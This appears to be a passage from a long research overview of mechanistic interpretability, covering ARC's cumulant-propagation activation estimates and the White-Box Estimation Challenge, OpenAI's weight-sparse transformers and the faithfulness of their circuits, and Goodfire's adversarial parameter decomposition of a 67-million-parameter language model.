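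In a network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, or 0.06 at width 256, so terms containing its higher powers are soon small enough to drop. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. ARC therefore separately handles terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, and for odd K it also tracks one summary number from the next order up. When ARC removed these two adjustments, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

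The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. At a width of n = 256, a table with a third cumulant for every triple has about 17 million entries. ARC found a way to store the same information in tables whose size grows with n² instead of n³. This factorised version gives the same answer and, for sufficiently wide networks, reduces computation by a factor of about n.

ARC proved that for networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, the factorised algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes n times longer, of order n²/ε². The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although ARC believes the proof can be extended. It also applies only when the squared error must be at most of order 1/n². For looser targets, ARC proved that its basic algorithm matches sampling. Both results hold on average over random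 weights, not for every individual network.

ARC's experiments used ReLU networks and compared the estimates with averages over 17 billion runs. At a width of 256, the factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers. With four layers, the factor was mostly between 10 and 100, and sometimes higher. With eight layers, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order was worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised it.

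Error grows with depth because each ReLU adds some approximation error, which later layers carry forward. ARC conjectures that the squared error, relative to the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. With K = 3, doubling the depth would make this bound eight times as large.

The method has its greatest advantage over sampling on rare events, and this is the result most relevant to ARC's aim of predicting rare failures. ARC replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events much rarer than 1 in 5,695, because the runs usually include none, and a single one leads to a large overestimate. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% even for events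 100 times rarer, about 1 in 570,000.

### A contest to improve the method

In late May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better algorithms, especially for deeper networks. Entrants submit a program that receives a network's weights and predicts the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, and lower scores are better. Shares below a tenth count as a tenth. Entrants may use any method, including sampling. In all three rounds, the budget was enough for about 65,000 runs of the network.

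| Networks | Width | Hidden layers | Parameters | Depth divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's experiment with four hidden layers | 256 | 4 | 0.3 million | 1/64 |
| Warm-up round | 256 | 8 | 0.5 million | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.1 million | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 16.8 million | 1/64 |

The leading entries in the warm-up round appeared to combine variants of ARC's third-cumulant algorithm with small trained networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) then announced networks four times as deep and $50,000 in prizes. The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

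These methods choose their inputs carefully. Doubling the input of one of these networks doubles every activation, so an average over inputs reduces to an average over directions, and it helps to spread the directions evenly. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) does this with a known mathematical construction and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of the published entries, describes a proof that little more can be gained this way. For an idealised version of the Phase 1 networks, no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions, with any positive weights, can reduce the error by more than about 0.02% compared with the complete construction.

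Entrants also saved computation by skipping neurons that rarely switch on. One entrant tried several cut-offs for how many times a neuron had to fire in 1,024 trial runs to be kept. Raising the cut-off from 1 to 8 barely changed the error, but a cut-off of 16 doubled it. Evidently, a neuron that is active on about 1% of inputs can matter a lot to the average.

To test whether a better implementation of cumulant propagation could have won, an entrant called trim_qewas replaced quantities inside an estimator with their true values. An estimator with a perfect mean and covariance at every layer would have come about fifth on the public leaderboard. Adding each neuron's exact third and fourth cumulants would have brought it level with second place at best. Estimates of this kind therefore lose at a depth of 32 even when the quantities they track are exact, because those quantities leave out too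 much, including the joint third cumulants of different neurons, which ARC's K = 3 algorithm tracks.

Analytic methods also improved somewhat. In *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, Cipo changed how ARC's algorithm compresses the cumulants at each layer. According to jamesrahenry, this cut the error by 77% compared with ARC's third-cumulant version, but the result was still about eight times worse than evenly spread sampling. Two other teams found that multiplying an analytic estimate by roughly 0.992 made it three times better, though jamesrahenry reports that nobody can derive the number. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC says it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

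Two entries at the top of the public leaderboard scored far better than any published technique could explain, and the organisers removed them at the end of Phase 1. An entrant also found that the 50 networks used for the public leaderboard were unusually easy. A set that easy would come up by chance about 1 time in 500.

### Wider and shallower networks

For Phase 2, ARC and AIcrowd made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This cut the ratio of depth to width by a factor of 8, back to the 1/64 of ARC's experiment with four hidden layers. If ARC's conjecture is right, the change lowers the limit on the third-cumulant algorithm's relative error by a factor of 8³ = 512.

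jamesrahenry had measured where the two approaches break even, and the results also suggested that the change would work. At a width of 64, sampling overtook the analytic method at about 24 layers, while at 1,024 it had not done so by 48. The Phase 1 networks were almost exactly at the break-even point for the basic versions of both.

The ranking of methods did reverse. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo published a cumulant-propagation entry that was in about tenth place on 10 September. It scored roughly 200 times better than pure sampling and 70 times better than ARC's example program, which tracks only means and covariances. ARC's published third-cumulant algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget on these networks, so 504aldo first had to reduce the computation it needed. Part of the reduction came from rearranging the calculation without changing its result. Adding an approximation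 of the fourth cumulants then halved the error without requiring more computation.

Most of the computation went into third cumulants. Each layer's ReLUs make the activations a little less like a bell curve, and the algorithm has to carry every layer's contribution through to the end. Leaving out even one layer's made the error about four times as large. The leaders on 10 September had a slightly lower error than 504aldo and used about 60% as much computation, and 504aldo did not know how they did it.

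These are provisional figures from a public leaderboard. The final ranking depends on a re-run with networks the entrants have not seen, but the gap between the methods' results is large enough that new networks are unlikely to put pure sampling ahead at this width and depth. An entrant on AIcrowd's forum said the winners would be announced on 15 November 2026.

### What AI agents did

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models and called this a reason for holding the contest. Each entry gets a clear score, so an AI agent can try many ideas and keep those that improve the score. ARC was unsure whether it could learn anything general from entries written mainly by AI.

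Entrants report that AI did most of the practical work. 504aldo, who entered alone, says that Anthropic's Claude wrote every line of the estimator, every test script and the research log, while 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. According to *Phase 1 write-up*, on an attempt to stabilise cumulant propagation at a depth of 32, Claude also proposed experiments and drafted the text. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. jamesrahenry found that nearly every write-up from the last days of Phase 1 disclosed that AI agents had largely run the experiments under human direction. One entrant who submitted an 82-page report never opened a code editor during the competition and was unsure whether to call themselves an "orchestrator" or a "curious sidekick".

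This evidence comes from people who chose to publish, and many of the highest-scoring entrants did not. It suggests that a person working with AI agents can now explore a well-defined problem like this very thoroughly. 504aldo lists 25 failed ideas, most with a measurement and a reason for the failure. The main work left for people was choosing what to test and checking the results. Trim_qewas's team recorded 396 findings, 113 of which corrected earlier conclusions. Another team built its estimator around a sophisticated trained component, then deleted the component and found that it had used 61% of the computation and contributed nothing.

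An entrant can also improve a score without understanding why the improvement works. 504aldo's approximation to the fourth cumulants relies on the observation that one part of the calculation is nearly proportional to the covariances, with a single constant for each layer. Claude offered an explanation for this pattern, which 504aldo labelled as unvalidated. Another team looked for the same pattern in its own algorithm and found a nearly perfect fit in the first layer but almost none by the fifteenth. The two teams had measured different quantities. 504aldo had also confused the covariances before and after ReLU in the write-up, and corrected the claim.

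### What random networks leave out

The Phase 2 networks have about 39,000 times as many parameters as the trained network that ARC failed to explain, yet their average outputs can be estimated well because their weights are random. In a wide random layer, thousands of small effects mostly cancel, and a few statistics describe what remains. The calculation uses every weight but assigns none of them a role, because a random network performs no task and has no algorithm to discover.

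Training creates relationships that do not cancel. In the 432-parameter network, for example, the activations of neurons 2 and 4 add up to roughly the largest number so far on every list. ARC expects that particular higher-order cumulants that are negligible in a random network can become important in a trained one, and its algorithm cannot identify which. ARC suspects that the algorithm will need "advice" specifying which ones to track, with a small update at each training step. Producing these updates is the inductive step, and ARC has no algorithm for it yet.

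One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution. The structure would capture what the network has learned, and a method like cumulant propagation could handle the remaining randomness. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a network could begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The relevant structure would then be in the scrambled output instead of in the weights.

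ARC has run one small test of the method during training. It trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using the method's estimate of the average loss instead of sampled inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. ARC suggests this may be because the estimates are only known to be good for random weights, and the weights stop being random as the network learns.

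ARC also does not know how to match sampling on narrow random networks when the required error is very small. Its 432-parameter network has only 16 neurons and applies them ten times, so its equivalent of depth divided by width is about 0.6, compared with 0.125 in Phase 1. Even if its weights were random, tracking more cumulants would probably help very little.

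## Language models trained to have few connections

Ordinary training lowers a network's loss but does nothing to keep its weights easy to understand. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI described language models they had trained to be easier to understand. An earlier study of an ordinary language model shows what they were trying to improve on.

### Choosing a name in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how the model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model gets roughly 80% of such sentences right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

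An attention layer has several heads, each of which scores and mixes earlier positions differently. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads and sorted them into seven classes. For example, name-mover heads produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads suppress the name of the subject, John. Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit behaves like the full model, leaves anything out or contains anything unnecessary. The results supported their explanation but showed gaps in it.

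The explanation gives each of the 26 heads a role but doesn't account for the weights inside them, which number about 5 million. It also leaves out the layers of ordinary neurons, as Leo Gao of OpenAI points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, but forced most of the weights to be zero, which removes the corresponding connections. Each neuron in an ordinary language model is connected to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a model with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

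After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each grid, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights, then gradually reduces the share it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Most of the models have eight layers and represent each piece of text by 2,048 activations. A standard transformer of this shape has about 400 million weights in its layers, so keeping 1 in 1,000 would leave about 400,000.

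Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they pruned the model, removing as much of it as possible while it could still do the task. Their algorithm gives an on/off switch to every node, meaning a neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes. It adjusts the switches to get a low loss on the task with few nodes switched on. A node switched off is fixed at its average activation over the training text. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

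The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, or dense, models with the same loss on general Python code. Setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights improved both circuit size and prediction, since each neuron then has fewer connections.

The main disadvantage of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but they can't skip much of the work when the zeros are scattered. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they think sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

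### How one model closes a quotation mark

In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections.

Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One, a detector, is positive for either kind of mark. The other, a classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector to locate the mark and copies the classifier's value to the end of the text. A positive value there raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

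For example, suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 5 and nine other pieces of text get 0. The mark then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94%, of the attention. If the classifier is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about 0.94 or −0.94.

The two neurons and the two parts of the attention head have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may matter for other behaviours, so the circuit is a complete account of the task but not of the components.

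Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 10 pieces of text average 0.2, but among 40 they average 0.05, less than a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore close too few brackets when a nested list is long, and it did, even without any pruning. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The averaging also let Gao and colleagues make the model close two brackets on a simple list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it.

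These predictions are strong evidence for the explanation because they concern inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. But Gao and colleagues analyzed only three of the 20 tasks by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose circuits that looked simple. They could explain only part of the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set.

### Average ablation and causal scrubbing

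When Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside a circuit with average activations, the model performed the task nearly as well as before. Removing the circuit from the full model badly damaged performance. They took their averages over the whole range of training text. Wang and colleagues had averaged over sentences from the name task, which is a less demanding test because those averages can still carry information about the task, for example that a name should come next.

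Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, is stricter. It replaces the activation of each supposedly irrelevant node with the value that node takes on another randomly chosen text. It also swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent. For instance, if only the classifier neuron's sign matters, any positive value it normally takes should work as well as any other.

Suppose a circuit adds 1 to the right answer's score, and a node outside it adds 3 or −3 equally often. With the node's output replaced by its average, 0, the circuit always gives the right answer. With the output replaced by one of the two values at random, the circuit fails half the time. If the full model succeeds, something else in it must cancel the node's effect, and the explanation has left that out. Using averages hides this kind of omission, much as ordinary ablation hides the noise that weakened compact proofs.

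Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. In early experiments, even the requirement about irrelevant nodes was much harder to meet than the average ablation test. To test the other requirement, they limited every node in a circuit to two values, which worked for some tasks but not others. For example, one node in the bracket model needs three values, for text outside a list, inside one list and inside two. They still thought average ablation was unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because unusual activations should hurt performance more than help it.

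That argument is weaker when an algorithm searches for the best nodes to remove, because the algorithm may find combinations whose removal happens to help. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested this on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as Gao and colleagues had reported, but the circuits didn't always match what the full model was doing.

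One task was to predict the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model averaged 81% probability on the right pronoun when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these found a circuit that used the second rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

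Drori also pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the sentence had to continue with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. This produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% right, even though there was no reason to expect the full model to contain a circuit for this task. Similar performance on choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

Drori replaced removed activations with zero instead of the average because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that averages might have given more faithful ones. The results therefore do not directly refute OpenAI's circuits, and Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. But they show that a small, readable circuit that performs well can still be a wrong explanation. The bracket circuit has better support than most because it predicted a failure of the unpruned model. A commenter on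 Drori's post proposed a stricter form of pruning, in which an adversary chooses which excluded nodes to remove in order to maximize the loss.

### The weights outside the circuits

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which argues for aiming at full understanding, Gao says that neurons and connections picked at random from these models are generally "not nearly as interpretable" as those in the chosen circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured this for single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026).

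The researchers set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a collection of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To pass, a rule had to apply to no more than half of the text. Keeping the weight only where the rule applied had to preserve at least 75% of its effect, and keeping it only elsewhere could preserve at most 25%. The final figures count weights whose rules reliably passed across ten samples of new text.

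| Model | Weights equal to zero | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | about 99% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | none forced to zero | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | none forced to zero | 0.4% |

In OpenAI's model, one neuron responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Separate rules describe these weights, including rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

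More than 99% of this model's parameters could be counted as explained because they are zero. All of the computation is in the other 1%, and 85% of those weights have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that their rules can refer only to nearby text, so some of the weights without a reliable rule may have a simple role that the method can't express. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. These results fall well short of understanding the model parameter by parameter, though they are at least ten times better than those for dense models.

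### Connecting sparse models to ordinary ones

Gao also accepts that the method itself can't scale to the most capable models. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026. The researchers hope instead to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in dense models.

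Gao and colleagues have also tried to link sparse and dense models directly, using what they call bridges. A bridge converts a dense model's activations at one point in the network into those of a sparse model, and back. They trained a sparse model together with its bridges so that a computation could start in one model and finish in the other with nearly the same output.

They then gave both models code with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's classifier to its value for a single mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar change to a feature that affects whether a line of code ends in a colon had a weaker effect. These experiments suggest that the dense model represents similar features, but not that it computes them the same way. Gao and colleagues suggest that bridges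 could be trained on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than covering everything a model does.

Others have looked for ways to get small circuits with less compute. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) left the weights dense but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. A language model described neurons and then used the descriptions to predict when each neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. In 14 of 15 examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reproduce the transformer's prediction almost fully. But each of these circuits explains only a single prediction, and every neuron still has hundreds of weights that nobody has explained.

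Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, started from GPT-2 small and replaced each grid of weights in its layers with a product of two sparse grids. After further training, the converted model had about the same loss as a sparse model they had trained from scratch with as many nonzero weights. The conversion needed less than 1% as much text, not counting GPT-2's original training. On two tasks, the two models had circuits of about the same size. On two others, including the task of choosing a name, removing the circuit harmed the converted GPT-2's performance but did almost no harm to the model trained from scratch. The comparison may be unfair to OpenAI's method, because Yan and colleagues left out its limit on how many activations can be nonzero, and Gao and colleagues had found that a mild limit helps. Yan and colleagues also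 tried their method on models with up to 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one grid at a time.

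## Splitting a language model's parameters into parts

Sparse training produces a new model that is easier to understand, whereas parameter decomposition rewrites an existing model's weights as a sum of simpler parts. Each part is intended to do one job, like the two components of the nine-parameter network. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and the research training programme MATS used this method on all four layers of a language model with 67 million parameters.

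Most research on language models starts from activations rather than parameters, using a second network such as a crosscoder to find features in them. As Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* explains, a larger second network tends to produce more and finer features rather than converging on one true set. The features also show what information is present in the model, but not how the weights produced it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the study of the 67-million-parameter model, adds that the second network computes differently from the original, so researchers cannot tell from its features which of the original weights to edit.

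### One matrix as a sum of parts

Suppose a layer multiplies two inputs, x and y, by a matrix (a grid of weights) with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Its outputs are 3x + y and x + 3y. Suppose also that the two inputs are always either equal, such as (1, 1), or opposite, such as (1, −1). The matrix is the sum of two others:

- A, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2);
- B, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

For the input (1, 1), A gives the right output, (4, 4), and B gives (0, 0). For (1, −1), A gives (0, 0) and B gives the right output, (2, −2). Each input therefore needs only one of the parts. The weight of 3 in the top left corner is 2 from A plus 1 from B, so it has no single role. The matrix could also be split into its two columns, but then each of these inputs would need both parts.

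A and B are rank-one matrices, the simplest kind of nonzero matrix. A multiplies the fixed list (2, 2) by x + y, and B multiplies (1, −1) by x − y. A rank-one matrix can be written as uvᵀ, where u is the fixed list and v holds the weights on the inputs. A matrix can be the sum of more rank-one parts than it has rows or columns, so the method can in principle handle superposition.

Parts that add up to the original, with only a few needed for each input, can still fail to explain the network. Suppose (1, 0) is also a possible input. The right output is (3, 1), to which A contributes (2, 2) and B contributes (1, −1). Someone could add a part C, with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0), that gives (3, 1) by itself, and a part D equal to −C that keeps the total unchanged. C would then seem to be all that (1, 0) needs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the extreme case, with a made-up part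 for every input, which amounts to a lookup table and explains nothing about how the network works.

The remedy is to require the right output no matter which of the supposedly unneeded parts remain. The trick fails this requirement because the output for (1, 0) is (0, 0) with C and D present, and (5, 3) with C and A present.

### Three versions of the method

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the method estimates how much each component matters on a given input (its attribution), selects a preset number of components with the highest attributions, and trains the components so that those few are enough.

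This version worked on toy networks, but Goodfire found it too computationally demanding and too sensitive to its settings. Each component was as large as the network's full set of weights, so storing the 38,912 components that researchers later used on the language model would have taken over a trillion numbers. The learned components also tended to shrink, a problem that *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reported fixing later in 2025.

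The stochastic version uses rank-one parts of single matrices, called subcomponents because one mechanism may need several. At this size, 38,912 of them take up only about 121 million numbers. The method also replaces the attributions with a direct test. Small networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance, g, on each input. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent, fully or partly, should not affect the output, and a value of 1 means that it has to stay. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by

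m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, m is always 1. If g is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1, so the network has to work with unneeded subcomponents present in any amount.

On a toy network with five features, Goodfire started with 20 subcomponents. The method assigned one to each feature and shrank the other 15 almost to zero. It also worked on three-layer networks whose mechanisms span several layers, which the first version could not handle reliably. But Goodfire had tested it only on networks where the right answer was already known.

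On language models, random removal was too weak a test because it rarely hits the worst combinations. After training with random removal alone, a deliberate search could find values of r that made the predictions worse than random guessing. The adversarial version, published in 2026, therefore searches during training for the values of r that do the most damage, and adjusts the subcomponents to limit that damage.

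The researchers had also noticed that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, one when the weighted sum was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. They added a penalty to break these up. The full loss is

L = 0.5 × Worst + 0.5 × Random + 0.0002 × Few + 0.0001 × Rare + 10⁷ × Sum

| Term | Definition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (W − Σuv)², averaged over all weights | Subcomponents add up to the original weights |
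| Few | Σgᵖ, averaged over tokens | Each token needs few subcomponents |
| Rare | Σgᵖ log₂(1 + n), averaged over tokens | Each subcomponent does one simple job |
| Random | D, with r drawn at random | Any subset works if it includes the needed subcomponents |
| Worst | D, with r from the search | The same, for the most damaging subsets |

A token is a word or part of a word, W is one of the original weights, and each Σ adds up all the subcomponents that apply. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predicted probabilities are from the original's and is zero when they are identical.

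The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 therefore adds 0.01 to the penalty at the start but 0.4 at the end, which pushes small values to exactly zero. In the Rare term, n is the total of gᵖ for one subcomponent over a batch of text. If a subcomponent with two jobs is fully important on 100 tokens, it contributes 100 × log₂(101), or about 666. Two subcomponents with 50 tokens each contribute about 567 in total, so splitting lowers the penalty. The Few term is 100 in both cases, so splitting does not lower it.

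An unlimited search would be too strict. Suppose 1,000 circuits that do nothing useful on an input each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some activation. Their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.3, but a search that removed all the negative ones would leave about 5. The compact proofs had the same problem with worst cases. The researchers make the search reuse its choices across many texts, so that it finds systematic faults instead of exploiting noise in one text.

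### The decomposition of a 67-million-parameter model

The model is a four-layer transformer trained on a large general collection of text. About 39 million of its parameters represent the 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary. The researchers decomposed only the other 28 million, which form 24 matrices.

The finished decomposition uses 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents. On average, 205 of those in use (2.1%) matter for any one token.

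| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Average number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 |

The full decomposition is not necessarily shorter than the original. Each subcomponent consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so the 9,972 in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights in the original. For one token, however, a person has to look at less than 3% of the original amount.

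How well the decomposition matches the model depends on what happens to the subcomponents with an importance of zero. The researchers measured the loss on new text and compared it with the model's loss at earlier points in its own training:

| What remains | Loss | Share of original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
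| Needed ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the needed subcomponents, the typical probability the model gives the correct next token falls from 6.7% to 5.3%. By this measure, the reduced model is about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training, though the text it writes still looks similar in most cases.

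The adversarial results are weaker. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after a 20-step search and 25.3 after 160 steps. Treating every token in the vocabulary as equally likely would give a divergence of at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents can therefore ruin the model's predictions. The researchers think a better method could resist such searches much better, but they do not know how much resistance is necessary.

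### What the subcomponents do

An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key from each earlier token to determine where to attend. Attention has usually been studied one head at a time, but most of the subcomponents here are spread over several heads. The researchers recovered three behaviours that pairs of these subcomponents produce in the second layer.

The first pair makes the model attend to recent tokens, especially the previous one. Its query subcomponent is needed on 96.7% of tokens and its key subcomponent on 99.8%. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query subcomponents had no visible effect.

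The same query also works with a key that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at different distances in different heads. This probably helps with tasks such as closing brackets, but the researchers did not trace how later layers use the information.

The third behaviour picks out phrases like "it is" and "there are". A query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and combines with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one for "there", "here" and "it". The detector is crude, since a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

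The researchers also traced some predictions through all four layers. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. One path uses attention in the last layer to carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to the next position. Another path responds to "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun. For "The prince lost", the corresponding path is less specific to gender, which suggests that "his" is the default. When the researchers kept only the six subcomponents needed to predict "his" after "The prince lost", the model also predicted "his" after "The princess lost".

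Six subcomponents were also enough to raise the probability of "her" to 90%. But when an adversarial search chose how much of the others to leave in, the probability fell below 0.05%. Pruning with an adversary, much as a commenter on Drori's post had proposed, gave a set of 150 subcomponents that kept the probability at 44% under such a search. The six therefore leave out most of what the model does at this point, including whatever suppresses other answers. In their announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say this casts doubt on most other methods for finding circuits, which don't use an adversary.

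Closing an angle bracket after "< u , v" involved 158 subcomponents. Attention in the second layer carries information about the open bracket forward, which helps trigger a more specific query for an opening bracket in the third layer. Removing two subcomponents from later in the calculation cut the probability of ">" from 55% to 5%. The model shifted towards other closing symbols such as ")", so it still predicted that something needed closing but had lost the information about which kind of bracket was open.

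### Editing a behaviour by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change one behaviour. The researchers found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". When they replaced the list u in one of these with a list that strongly favours the letter "o", the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Making "o" more likely after every colon would not have worked, because most colons are not part of emoticons.

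They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small addition to the weights. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit, but text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The researchers call the task cherry-picked because they chose it after seeing that a few subcomponents dealt almost exclusively with emoticons. The edit is good evidence that this subcomponent has the role they assigned to it, but weak evidence about the other 9,971.

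### How much of the model people have explained

The decomposition covers 42% of the model's parameters, but people have interpreted far less than that. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a label of about eight words for each of the 10,000 most active subcomponents. It based each label on up to 30 passages where the subcomponent mattered and on statistics about the tokens involved. Some labels are wrong or incomplete. For example, the labels for two query subcomponents don't mention that these subcomponents respond mainly to positions near the start of a text.

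The researchers describe about 100 subcomponents individually, roughly 1% of those in use. Most descriptions cover when a subcomponent is active and which others it influences. In a few, the researchers admit they failed to explain the subcomponent, such as one that seems to wait for a closing symbol nobody could identify. One subcomponent on the path from "princess" responds to female names but also to scientific text, so even the best-studied examples do not all have a single clear role.

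The descriptions also leave out the functions that connect subcomponents. The links between subcomponents show only how strongly one affected another on a particular prompt, so nobody could use them to calculate the model's output without the model itself. Between two subcomponents there may be thousands of neurons with nonlinear functions, and the researchers have only preliminary evidence that the interactions there are simple. No part of this model has an explanation as complete as ARC's account of the 10-parameter network, which follows the calculation from input to output.

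### Is there one correct decomposition?

When the researchers gave the method between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, it always used 6,500 to 7,000 of them, by a slightly different count. This is encouraging because activation-based methods produced more features whenever they were allowed more.

But repeated runs produce different subcomponents. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between each subcomponent and its closest match in another run was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a label applies to one valid way of dividing up the weights, and another run could produce a different description of the same model.

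*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) makes a similar criticism, arguing that a matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone do not determine which one reflects the model's mechanisms. Its method learns activation features and weight components together, with each feature switching one component on or off. It also trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix they came from, whereas the adversarial method evaluates them by the whole model's output.

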